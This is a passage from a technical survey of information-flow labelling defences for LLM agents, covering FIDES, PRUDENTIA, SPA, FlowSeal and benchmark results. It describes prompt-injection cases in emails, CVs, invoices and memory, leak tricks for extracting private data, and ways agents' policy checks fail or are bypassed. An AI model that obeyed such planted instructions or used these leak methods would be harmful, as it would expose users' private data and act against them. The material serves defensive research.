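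Pasted text is harder to label because many designs trust everything in the user's message. Costa and colleagues, for example, assume that user messages are trusted and public. If an employee copies a paragraph from a web page and asks for a summary, the page's author has written part of a trusted message. The interface can record that the employee pasted the text, but usually not who wrote it, so it can't distinguish the employee's notes from a stranger's instructions. Where an assistant accepts a prompt contained in a web address, labelling is easier because the program that opens the link receives the prompt before the user does and can mark it untrusted.

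The code around the model can lose labels too. Garby and colleagues describe a leak in CaMeL, an agent design that the next section covers, which follows a pattern known since the early work on information flow. In simplified form, with a secret balance:

```
rich := true
tmp := true
if balance > threshold then tmp := false
if tmp then rich := false
if rich then send email
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the third line sets tmp to false and labels it secret. The fourth line does nothing, so rich keeps its original value and its public label, and the program sends the email. If the balance is low, no email goes out. The recipient can therefore tell whether the balance is above the threshold, even though no secret label reached the last line. A monitor that labels only the assignments that run misses this leak, but a checker that examines both branches beforehand, as a compiler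 does, catches it.

### One email taints the session

A model call mixes its inputs, even if each one is correctly labelled. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label propagation through language models as an open problem, so for now the output has to carry the join, or combination, of all the input labels.

An agent's output returns to its context and becomes input to the next model call. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to read the calendar and thirty emails, one of them from a client. Everything the model then produces in that conversation is labelled secret and untrusted. If the employee next asks it to send a particular file to a colleague outside the company, a strict policy has to block the tool call because the model chose it after reading the client's email, even if the client only asked about parking. Researchers call this spread of labels "label creep"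 or "taint explosion".

One remedy is to keep untrusted text in a separate conversation. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language in which a program can fork a conversation, let the model read an email in the copy, and then discard the copy. The returned value is still untrusted, but the main conversation stays untainted as long as the program keeps that value out of it. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code. The proof accounts for random model outputs, but it does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. A program can endorse untrusted values only with an explicit command, which an auditor can find. Endorsing a value does not weaken the confidentiality guarantee.

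They tested an agent written in this language on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in an agent's tool results. The attack succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. Forking works well for tasks such as extracting a date, but it doesn't help when the employee wants the email to determine what the agent does next.

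### Regenerating the answer from fewer inputs

Often the model didn't need the untrusted document at all. Siddiqui and colleagues use this to give the output a more permissive label, meaning a less secret or more trusted one:

1. The model answers the question x from the full set of documents C, which gives an answer y.
2. For each more permissive label L, the system removes the documents whose labels do not fit under L. It then measures how well the model predicts y from the remaining documents, C_L.
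3. If the prediction is nearly as good, the model answers again from C_L alone, and the system returns this new answer with the label L.

"Nearly as good" means that perplexity, the measure on which lower is better, rises by no more than a chosen tolerance λ:

```
PPL(y | x, C_L) − PPL(y | x, C) ≤ λ
```

In one of their examples, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A trusted source gives approximately 8.4 million, an untrusted one gives around 8 million, and the model answers 8.4 million. If the perplexity of that answer is 1.10 with both sources and 1.15 with the trusted one alone, the difference of 0.05 is small enough when λ is 0.2. The model then answers again from the trusted source, and the answer counts as trusted.

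The guarantee comes from the third step. If the test wrongly classifies a document as unimportant, the new answer may be worse, but the removed document still can't have affected the answer's text. A prompt injection in that document can't affect the text either, because the model doesn't read the document on the second run.

The tests used the Llama 2 models, which are now old. A better label was possible in 20 of 40 short agent conversations, and the method found it in 17 of those with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. It did less well on news articles, where a better label was possible for only 647 of 3,465 questions and the method found it for about 57 per cent of those with the smaller model. Answering the other 2,818 questions required the untrusted article, so no method of this kind can improve their labels.

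The guarantee covers the text of the new answer but not the choice of label, which the system makes after reading everything. Suppose a client asks whether a product launch is on schedule, and the assistant has a public press release and a secret memo. If the memo changes nothing, the client immediately gets an answer based on the press release. If the memo reports a delay, the label stays secret and the reply waits for approval, so a client who notices the wait learns something about the memo.

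An attacker can also exploit the choice. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that distracting text can keep the system from ever improving the label, and they class this as degrading the service. Under the formal definition it is also a failure of robustness, because the attacker can affect whether a release happens, though here only by preventing it. Both problems disappear if the system fixes the label in advance and retrieves only documents that fit under it. Siddiqui and colleagues mention this option for cases where the answer's use is known beforehand. It amounts to the access-controlled retrieval described earlier, with an integrity label added.

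### Measuring influence inside the model

Later methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which inputs influenced an answer, without generating a new one. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer et al., 2026) slightly changes the numbers that represent a passage and measures how far the next-token probabilities move. In the paper's example, a CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The instruction has an estimated influence of 82 bits on the recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's hiring criteria and 16 for the rest.

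They proved an upper bound on the information that flows from a passage to the output:

```
I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(Id + τM) + o(τ)   as τ → 0
```

Here U is a random change to the passage, τ is the size of that change, and Y is the next token. The matrix M describes how strongly the output responds to changes in each direction, and Id is the identity matrix. The error term o(τ) becomes negligible compared with τ as the changes shrink. The bound therefore applies to very small changes to the existing text, whereas an attacker replaces whole sentences.

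Štorek and colleagues tested whether high scores identify runs with successful injections or leaks of private data, using benchmarks that mark the planted or private words. Using the 50 highest-scoring tokens, they found that a run with a successful injection ranked above one without in 91 to 92 per cent of comparisons, averaged over six models. For leaks of private data, the figure was only 75 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The full system also passes the highest-scoring passages to another language model, which decides whether to allow the action, so the outcome again depends on a judgement about content.

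Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, found a weakness in such measurements, which contain a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the token that the model chose. When p is 0.99, the factor is 0.01. If an injection makes a hiring agent nearly certain of its recommendation, the injection's measured influence could therefore be small. Sightline instead uses the model's attention to earlier tokens. It learns from labelled examples which attention reflects real use, and sets its threshold to miss a chosen share of real influences, such as 1 per cent.

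In calls to language models from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects, only 12 to 14 per cent of the inputs had no effect on the output, which made their labels unnecessary. When set to miss 1 per cent of the inputs that did affect the output, Sightline removed 43.9 to 65.6 per cent of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. If these rates held evenly, about 130 of every 1,000 inputs would have unnecessary labels, and Sightline would remove 57 to 85 of those labels and wrongly remove about nine of the other 870. In an agent, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the integrity policy.

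The promised 1 per cent is an average, and it applies only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Attackers have a strong incentive to write text that doesn't resemble them. Unless the answer is regenerated, an input whose influence was missed still affects it, but the input's label is lost. These tools are better suited to investigating incidents and deciding what to show a reviewer than to authorising a release.

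### Keeping labels between tasks

An assistant with a memory can carry untrusted text from one day to the next. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and remember its details. The invoice lists an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The money goes to the attacker, even though the request is legitimate and the agent's plan may be correct.

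SPA stores each result in three parts: the value itself (here the account number), its label, and a description of the value that the planner wrote before any tool ran. On Tuesday the planner reads only the description and refers to the stored value without seeing it. When the program fetches the value, it also gets the original label. If a model has summarised an untrusted email in the meantime, the summary is untrusted too. The payment tool requires trusted input, so a check rejects the plan before anything runs.

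Girrens and Wang split 97 AgentDojo tasks into sequences of two to five requests and tested SPA with a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano:

| Configuration | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded | Stored results reused when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks, planner sees stored values | 65.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| No label checks, stored values hidden | 62.5% | 0.3% | 95.4% |
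| Label checks, stored values hidden | 35.3% | 0.2% | 89.9% |

The experiment measures the drawbacks of the labels much better than their benefits. Attacks almost always failed even without label checks, partly because SPA fixes its plan before reading any tool results. Girrens and Wang concede that the attack they used is a weak test of instructions that lie dormant in memory. The label checks stopped about 45 per cent of runs and cut the share of completed tasks nearly in half.

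Much of this loss of usefulness is inherent in the policy. For example, SPA would also refuse to pay a genuine invoice, because that comes from outside too. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields separately, setting different requirements for different tool parameters, and endorsing data after an explicit check. For an invoice, a program could compare the account number with the company's list of suppliers and endorse the number only if it matches.

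### Signed prompts

SPA's labels are safe as long as they stay inside one system. When agents run on different machines or belong to different teams, the receiving agent needs evidence that nobody has altered the label or the text. Rajagopalan and Rao attach a digital signature to every prompt. If an agent derives a new prompt from an old one, the new prompt includes its parent's signature and a copy of the user's original request, so a program can verify the whole chain.

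Each prompt also carries a policy that can only become stricter. A derived prompt may use a resource only if the parent prompt, the tool and the organisation all allow it, and a denial by any of them is final. If the user's request to analyse sales data denies access to passwords, no prompt derived from it can regain that access, whatever the model has read. The agent's memory gets similar protection from a chain of hashes, which are short fingerprints of data:

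```
H_(n+1) = SHA256(H_n ‖ signature ‖ result)
```

Changing an entry changes every fingerprint after it. Rajagopalan and Rao report that their defences detected every attack in a set covering six categories, with no false positives. They chose the attacks themselves, and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform they built on, so the result needs independent confirmation.

A signature identifies the agent that issued a prompt, not the people whose text influenced it. If an agent reads a poisoned document and then writes a harmful prompt, it signs that prompt with its own valid key. The hash chain likewise preserves a poisoned search result unchanged. The inherited policy limits the damage, but a user who wants a summary of their emails sent to their manager has to allow both reading and sending. A harmful prompt that uses only those two permissions passes every signature check.

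Signatures work best as evidence for provenance labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation, or code changes from an authenticated maintainer, might justify a less restrictive label. A signature still identifies the text's author after the text has passed through an untrusted website or someone else's email. The system must also combine that label with the labels of everything else the model reads.

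### Four cases

Whether a system can enforce robust declassification depends mainly on what it has recorded about its inputs by the time it releases something.

| Case | Example | Can the system enforce the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| The source of each input is known | An employee asks the assistant to send a file, and a client's email stays in a separate conversation | Yes, if the labels are correct and every release passes a check outside the model. The check refuses any release that untrusted text could have influenced. |
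| One model call mixes sources | The model reads a private calendar and a client's email, then writes a reply | Only by withholding the reply, or by generating it again from inputs that the system selected in advance. A useful reply that depends on both sources needs a weaker condition. |
| An honest user pastes someone else's text | An employee pastes a web page into their message and asks for help with it | No, if the whole message counts as trusted. If the interface labels the pasted part untrusted, this becomes a case of known or mixed sources. |
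| The user is the attacker | An employee asks for a colleague's salary, or a customer probes the system prompt | Yes, for data that access control keeps out of the model's context. No, for secrets in the context, because the attacker's message influences every reply. A program can still endorse narrow requests, which gives qualified robustness. |

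## Checking an agent's tool calls against the release policy

Labels protect data only if a program uses them to refuse some actions. In an agent, the best time to check them is just before a tool runs. FIDES, an agent design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, checks every call then. In their example, an employee asks the agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to the employee's manager. One email in the mailbox contains an instruction to send the top message to an attacker.

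### The Project X task, step by step

The planner is the part of the agent that decides what happens next. In each round it can query the model, call a tool, or finish with a reply to the user. Every message in the conversation carries an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The context label combines all of these labels using the rules described earlier.

Suppose Alice makes the request, Maria is her manager, and the agent finds three emails. Her colleague Bob sent one to Alice and Maria and another to Alice alone, and a stranger sent the third to Alice. Costa and colleagues take an email's permitted readers to be its sender and recipients. Suppose also that Bob's emails count as trusted because the mail server has authenticated him. In an ordinary agent with labels added, the context label changes as follows:

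| Step | Event | Integrity of the context | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice makes her request | Trusted | Everyone |
| 2 | The model proposes a call that reads the emails | Trusted | Everyone |
| 3 | The three emails enter the context | Untrusted | Alice |
| 4 | The model proposes a call that sends an email | Untrusted | Alice |

The model's output gets the label of the whole context. In step 4, this label applies to the choice of tool and to every argument, including the recipient's address. A tool's result gets the combined label of the call, its arguments and the data the tool read. The context label can therefore only become stricter as the conversation continues.

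The check takes place after step 4, before the email goes out. Ordinary code, rather than the model, compares the labels on the proposed call with the policy for that tool and determines whether the call passes. A failed check ends the run in the formal design, but in the experiments the planner received an error message and could try something else.

The stranger's attack and the summary Alice asked for both fail this check, because both calls come from an untrusted context that includes information Maria is not allowed to read.

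### Two policies for tool calls

FIDES builds its rules from two policies. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a later paper from the same group, call them trusted action and permitted flow:

- Trusted action: the agent may make a consequential call, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced it.
- Permitted flow: the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

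For a call to a tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ, the conditions are

```
Trusted action:   I(f) ⊔ I(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ I(aₙ) = trusted
Permitted flow:   R ⊆ S(a) for every argument a that the call sends
```

Here I(f) is the integrity label of the decision to call the tool, and I(a₁) is the label of the first argument. R is the set of people who will receive the data, and S(a) is the set of people allowed to read a.

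The following table shows what the policies do when each argument has the label of its own source, rather than that of the whole context:

| Proposed call | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Both required | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger's email makes the model send Bob's private message to the stranger | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| The stranger's email makes the model send Maria a message that Bob already sent her | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
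| Alice tells the agent to send a confidential company file to an outside auditor | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Alice tells the agent to send the file to a colleague who may read it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The permitted-flow policy limits the confidential data that a prompt injection can leak, but it does not prevent the injection itself. If the stranger's email makes the model delete a message, the policy does not block the deletion, because no data leaves. Deletions and payments therefore need the trusted-action policy.

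Costa and colleagues say that requiring trusted action but not permitted flow corresponds to a form of robust declassification. In the auditor's case, for example, the file goes to someone who could not read it before, but only Alice's request influenced the call, so the release can be assumed to be intentional. The formula also resembles the typing rule by Myers and colleagues. I(f) corresponds to the program-counter label, and the arguments' labels correspond to the label on the declassified data.

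The experiments used a weaker version of trusted action that checks I(f) and ignores the integrity of the arguments. For tools that send emails and messages, meeting either trusted action or permitted flow was enough. Messages containing untrusted links failed permitted flow because a link can carry data out. Of the 27 tools with a policy, 21, including those for payments and password changes, needed only the weaker form of trusted action.

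### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

FIDES can complete the Project X task because it hides the emails from the planner. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context's, the program stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It does this field by field, so the planner might see an email's date but not its text. The planner can use the name as an argument in a later call, and the program substitutes the stored value just before the check.

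FIDES also has a quarantined model, a separate model call that reads untrusted text, has no tools, and only returns a value. Alice's task now takes three calls:

1. The planner calls the email tool, and the program stores the texts in variables.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise them. The program stores the summary in another variable, with the combined label of the emails.
3. The planner calls the sending tool with Maria's address and the name of the summary variable.

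The planner never reads the stranger's instruction, so its context remains trusted. If Maria's address comes from Alice or from a company directory that outsiders cannot edit, the recipient is trusted too. The quarantined model reads the instruction but has no tool for sending email.

The summary is still untrusted, so the strict formula for trusted action would block it, but the version used in the experiments allows it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. It might also make the model copy a remark from Bob's private email into the summary, which Maria would then read. The stranger would have influenced what the agent released, though not whether it sent a summary or to whom. This version therefore meets only half the requirements of robust declassification, like Zdancewic's early rule, which required a trusted context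 but not trusted data.

The design does best on tasks whose plan is the same whatever the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and a final response solves it for every possible state of the data. If D is the set of possible states and P(d) is the set of sequences that solve the task in state d, then the condition is

```
⋂ P(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D
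```

Otherwise the task is data-dependent, and the planner has to learn something from the data. These examples show the difference:

| Task | What the planner must learn | Can FIDES do it with the context still trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the latest three emails | Nothing | Yes, by passing a variable |
| Summarise the emails and send the summary | Nothing, although some model must read them | Yes, with the quarantined model |
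| Create an event if an email asks for a meeting | Whether there is a request | Only if the policy accepts a yes or no derived from untrusted text |
| Carry out the instructions in an email | The instructions | No |

For the last task, the planner can open the variable and read the email, but this makes the context untrusted, and most consequential calls then fail the check. CaMeL, the design in which Garby and colleagues found a leak, does not give its planner this option. The planner writes the plan as code, and according to Kolluri and colleagues, the plan cannot depend on tool results. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a more permissive system, ELBA, whose subagents can keep calling tools after reading untrusted text, as long as the label rules allow each call.

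The labels on arguments stop secret data from being copied into a forbidden call, but an observer can still infer something about the data from the agent's choice of calls. The next section covers such leaks.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack messaging system. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals, such as making the agent send money. To test security, Costa and colleagues combined each task with every attack goal from the same environment and put the attacker's text into data the agent would read. They used an attack whose author knows which tools the agent has. AgentDojo doesn't label its data, so they marked every field of a given type as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used that type.

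When an ordinary agent used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 152 attacks succeeded. A defence that asks the model to discard unnecessary tools at the start reduced this to 20. No attack succeeded against FIDES with policy checks. Without them, 21 did, because the planner sometimes opened a variable and followed the instructions in it.

AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks. The researchers rejected all three after reading the records, so the reported zero involves some judgement. Across all the agents, they rejected cases in which the program had blocked the call, the policy allowed a harmless action, or the attack only changed the text of a reply. FIDES does not try to prevent attacks that only change the text, such as one that makes a travel agent recommend a particular place, although the reply can carry a label marking it as untrusted.

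The checks were costly. This table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack, averaged over the four environments:

| Agent | Policy checks | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | No | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary agent | Yes | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES | No | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| FIDES | Yes | 50.0% | 60.8% |

The paper reports that FIDES has a higher task completion rate than an ordinary agent with the same checks, by 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a reasoning model also from 2024. Compared with an ordinary agent without protection, its completion rate is about 34 points lower with GPT-4o and 23 points lower with o1.

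Some of the loss is the intended effect of the policy. About 43 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks are data-dependent, compared with 5 per cent of workspace tasks and 10 per cent of travel tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the resulting payment. Other failures came from the model's planning mistakes. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but the planner retrieved a list of channels anyway, which made its context untrusted unnecessarily. Such mistakes were less common with o1.

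One task passed the checks when it perhaps should not have. The user asked the agent to change the password if there was a suspicious transaction. The program hid the transactions' descriptions from the model but showed it their amounts, which were labelled as trusted because no attack in AgentDojo uses them. The model saw a large amount and changed the password. In a real bank, amounts may not be safe to trust, because someone who pays money into the account chooses the amount as well as the description and could trigger the change.

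AgentDojo's attacks are also becoming too weak to measure what such checks add. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that every model tested in the Slack environment resisted all 105 attacks, even with policy enforcement switched off. The test used the CaMeL and ELBA agents, whose designs already separate untrusted text, so the resistance may not be due to the models alone. The paper also notes that OpenAI's automated attack system, GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

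### Asking for fewer approvals

A company might reasonably object to losing 23 points of task completion to stop attacks that new models usually resist. Kolluri and colleagues reply that the comparison is unfair because cautious products do not let an agent take every action by itself. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, can read data on its own but asks the user before making other tool calls. If such an agent completes 84 per cent of its tasks, a person may have approved several steps in each one.

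They therefore count approvals. TCR@k is the task completion rate with at most k approvals per task:

```
TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals / all tasks
```

Earlier work compared a protected agent that was allowed no approvals (k = 0) with an unprotected agent that had, in effect, unlimited approvals. Label checks can reduce the number of approvals because a person needs to approve only the calls that fail.

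Kolluri and colleagues also built PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES in which the tool descriptions state each tool's policy and the planner tracks its own context label. The planner is instructed to explain why it needs to open a variable before doing so, and to list the calls it expects to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the variable's contents. For example, if an email contains a to-do list with ten items that each need a consequential call, endorsing the email replaces ten separate approvals with one.

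PRUDENTIA has no similar shortcut for declassification. Whether private data should go to a particular person depends heavily on the situation, so the researchers preferred to have the user approve each call that requires declassification.

These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs. The last column adds up the approvals for all completed tasks:

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
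|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA needed about one approval for every eleven completed tasks, and FIDES about one for every two. With no approvals, PRUDENTIA completed slightly more tasks than the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. This answers the objection well, at least for a capable model. With GPT-4o, however, PRUDENTIA needed 23.8 approvals to FIDES's 7.8, and completed fewer tasks when no approvals were given.

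Planning around the policy is also more expensive. With GPT-4o, a task cost an average of 3.9 to 6.3 US cents, depending on the environment, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for an ordinary agent with label checks. The researchers had not tried to reduce this cost.

The approval counts come from runs without attacks, and they don't measure how carefully people would read each request. Kolluri and colleagues assume that users approve harmless calls and stop malicious ones. People may well pay more attention to each request when there are fewer, but each one can also matter more. If Alice endorses the email with the to-do list and misses a planted eleventh item, whoever planted it can influence every later call in the conversation. This is qualified robustness, where the check before endorsement is Alice's reading of the email.

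PRUDENTIA needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents. The agent had to comment on or upvote a post on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites that contained planted instructions. These instructions diverted an ordinary agent from its task in 14.6 to 61.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the site, and never diverted PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every model. But commenting and upvoting are data-independent, so PRUDENTIA could leave everything users had written in variables.

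Other work tries to let an agent recover after it has read something untrusted. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) check each tool call twice. Before the tool runs, their program evaluates the combined labels and the history of the task. Afterwards, it checks the actual result before admitting it to the context. If the result is unsuitable, the policy can specify how the agent may continue. They report that the agent kept 64.2 to 91 per cent utility and that no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If the runs were independent, the true success rate of the same attacks could still be as high as about 0.2 per cent. This limit does not apply to new attacks.

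### Checks inside the database

A database, unlike a language model, can trace exactly which rows contributed to each result of an operation such as a join or an average, because the rules of the query language determine this.

Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, use this in FlowGuard, a policy language for databases that agents query. An administrator writes a rule once, and the system adds it to every query that uses the table. Because the check does not depend on how the agent came to write the query, an injected instruction cannot talk the database out of it. A rule for publishing average salaries might look like this:

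```
POLICY OVER salaries
CONSTRAINT count(distinct employee_id) >= 3
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

If the agent requests the average salary in each department, the database also counts the employees included in each average and drops any average based on fewer than three. It therefore withholds the average for a two-person department, where each member could use it to work out the other's pay. An ordinary access rule can't do this because it only controls who may use the salary table and doesn't check how many people's salaries an answer combines.

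FlowGuard can handle integrity similarly. Each row gets a field that records whether someone has checked it, and rows written by users or agents start as unchecked. A rule then removes every result that an unchecked row contributed to. Suppose a merchant hides instructions in the description of a tea, and a shop's agent asks for product descriptions to summarise. The agent won't receive that description, but it also won't receive honest descriptions that nobody has checked, so the shop needs a workable way to check them. Summers and colleagues mention pattern matching as an option, but it would be a weak basis for trusting natural language.

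Early tests of FlowGuard measured its speed but not its security. In a set of standard database queries run under one policy, it added almost no time to most of them. Its overhead was at least ten times smaller than that of methods that first record where every result came from.

Sequences of queries remain an open problem. Suppose ten employees earn 45,000 on average, and nine of them earn 44,000 on average. Both answers satisfy the salary rule, but together they reveal the tenth person's pay:

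```
10 × 45,000 − 9 × 44,000 = 54,000
```

Summers and colleagues note that a series of queries can violate a policy even if no single query does. They have not extended the method to other tools, which do not record data flow in a compatible form.

### Leaks without planted commands

An outsider may not need to hijack an agent to get private data from it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) examines people who obtain such data through ordinary-looking requests. In the paper's running example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental-health diagnosis, and his former wife, Emily, wants to learn it. The agent has a detailed prompt with instructions to get Mark's consent whenever someone requests information.

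Emily avoids making what looks like a request for information. In one version, she asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared page. In another, she gives it a list of true and invented facts about Mark and asks it to delete the wrong ones, so that the remaining entries are true. In a third, she asks for a one-word reply by email while a shared page asks for the details. These are the shares of sensitive items that leaked:

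| Emily's method | Consent rules in the prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting the wrong entries | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Splitting the request between two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal, the researchers' own defence, uses a program to intercept every call that writes or shares something. Recipients the data's owner has approved may receive the data. If the recipient is unknown and the agent has read protected records, a separate model compares those records with the outgoing text and returns only "safe" or "blocked". In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion method leaked 34.7 per cent of the items under a defence that uses a model's advice, and none under FlowSeal.

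The agent can't skip the check because it runs in code, but the answer still comes from a model. When the researchers replaced this model with one that always returned "safe", leakage through the shared page rose to 24.9 per cent. When the answer was always "blocked", the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks. The separate model doesn't receive Emily's messages, but her request helps determine the text it evaluates, so its verdict is untrusted and the release is not robust.

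FlowSeal completed 72.4 per cent of ordinary tasks that required no sensitive data, close to the 75.9 per cent of the best prompt-based defence. In another test, where the request was legitimate and the person concerned was willing to consent, FlowSeal released only 32.7 per cent of the requested items, compared with 61.0 to 85.6 per cent for the other defences, mainly because its agent asked for consent less often. This is a considerable drawback for an assistant whose job includes sharing private data with the right people.

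Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES. They write that its model enforces the policies, but Costa and colleagues designed it to enforce them in code. If Emily asked the agent to write Mark's diagnosis on her page, FIDES would block the write, given the right labels, because the action would be untrusted and Emily is not allowed to read the diagnosis.

The deletion method is harder to stop. If the agent reads Emily's request as untrusted text, the trusted-action policy blocks the deletions. But Jane may consider the request harmless and tell the agent herself to tidy the list. The action is then trusted, and in the FIDES experiments the deletion tools had no other policy. To prevent the leak, someone would have to recognise that deleting an entry on a shared page sends information to everyone who can read the page, and apply the permitted-flow policy to that tool as well. Girrens and Wang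 similarly note that when a system has custom rules for each tool, its guarantees depend on every rule being correct and complete.

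## Releasing values computed from secret and untrusted text

Rules for individual tools can control whether an agent may send a message and who may receive it, but they do much less to control the contents of a message that a model wrote after reading private emails and a stranger's email together. In the Project X task, Alice's request determines that the agent sends a summary to her manager, Maria, but the stranger can still influence what the quarantined model puts in the summary.

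### An approved message with steered contents

Robust declassification compares two possible sets of secrets under two attacks. Suppose that Bob's private email to Alice may or may not mention that he is looking for another job, and that the quarantined model always gives the same answer to the same input. Maria might then receive these summaries:

| The stranger's email | Bob's email does not mention a job search | Bob's email mentions a job search |
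|---|---|---|
| Contains only project news | Testing is on schedule. | Testing is on schedule. |
| Contains a request to include colleagues' personal plans | Testing is on schedule. | Testing is on schedule. Bob is looking for another job. |

Maria can tell the two possibilities apart with the hostile email but not with the harmless one. The stranger has therefore influenced what the release reveals, so the release is not robust. The summary is also both secret and untrusted, so the rules of Cecchetti and colleagues forbid its release.

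The summary does harm even if the stranger never sees it, because Maria learns something Bob told only Alice. If the recipient is instead an outside client working with the stranger, the stranger gets the information too.

Garby and colleagues credit the division between a planner and a quarantined model to Simon Willison, who called it the dual-LLM pattern. The quarantined model can't call tools, but an instruction in an email can still affect the value it returns. That value can reveal only what the quarantined model has read, so the program should give the model as little text as possible.

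One way to do this is to read each document in a separate call. In an example by Garby and colleagues, a program extracts postcodes from three addresses in three separate copies of a conversation, so that no address can affect another's result. An agent could summarise the Project X emails in the same way. The call that read the stranger's email would not receive Bob's, so the stranger's email could not bring Bob's remark into a summary. The program could send Maria only the summary of the email that Bob had sent to both her and Alice, without declassifying anything.

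Separate calls don't help when the answer depends on comparing secret text with untrusted text, such as checking whether a client's proposed date clashes with a deadline in a private email. To release such an answer, a company has to accept a weaker condition than robust declassification. The company can limit how much information the answer can contain, or have trusted code or a person check the answer.

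### Limiting an answer to a few values

In FIDES, the planner can require the quarantined model to answer with a specific type of value, such as yes or no or an item from a list. The software enforces the type through constrained decoding, which limits the model to tokens that fit the required format. Costa and colleagues add the type to the value's label and order the types by how much information they can carry, from yes or no up to free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text.

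For example, a user may ask the agent to create a calendar event if one of three emails contains a meeting request. The planner queries the quarantined model for a yes or no answer. If it reads a yes, a second quarantined call extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading the contents. Restricting the answer to yes or no limits the emails' influence on whether the agent creates an event, but the event's details are still untrusted text. Costa and colleagues left typed outputs out of their experiments because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them, so they did not measure how well this works.

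A choice among n values carries at most log₂ n bits. Over k answers there are nᵏ possible sequences, so

```
information in k answers ≤ k · log₂ n bits
```

To learn a random 128-bit key, an attacker with no other information needs at least 128 / log₂ n answers, rounded up:

| Type of answer | Possible values | Bits per answer | Answers needed for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 128 |
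| One item from a list of eight | 8 | 3 | 43 |
| One of the next 30 days | 30 | 4.9 | 27 |
| A whole number below one million | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 7 |
| 22 characters from an alphabet of 64 | 2¹³² | 132 | 1 |

A limit on each answer therefore protects the key only if the number of answers is also limited. After 20 yes-or-no answers, the attacker's chance of guessing the whole key is still at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁸. After 128 answers, the attacker may know the whole key. As with the email assistant's monthly limit, the count has to cover all conversations and recipients together.

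The count also has to include every outcome the attacker can observe. If the agent sends nothing when a check fails, silence is a third answer besides yes and no. Each answer can then reveal up to 1.58 bits, and 81 questions are enough.

Counting bits works well for long random keys, but many secrets are much smaller. Whether a colleague has a particular illness, for example, is only one bit. The number of bits is also a poor measure of an attacker's influence on actions, since one false "yes" can trigger a payment of any size.

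The list of permitted values must also be fixed before the model reads anything secret. If the quarantined model writes its own list of eight options after reading the emails, it can put Bob's plans into one of them.

For the Project X summary, the planner could fix four values in advance (on schedule, delayed, blocked and unclear) and have a program send Maria the matching sentence. Each report could leak at most two bits, so leaking a 128-bit key would take at least 64 weeks at one report a week. None of the four sentences mentions Bob. The stranger might still make the model choose "delayed" when the project is on schedule, and Maria would lose the details that made the summary useful.

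### Trusted code that issues one value for one use

Some tasks need a value that cannot be chosen from a short list, such as a file path. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a programming agent that reads the log of a failed software test. The agent may use the log to identify the file that failed, but should not use it to decide which tool to call next or whether a change counts as approved, even if the log contains the word "approved".

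In this design, a value from the log reaches a tool in four steps:

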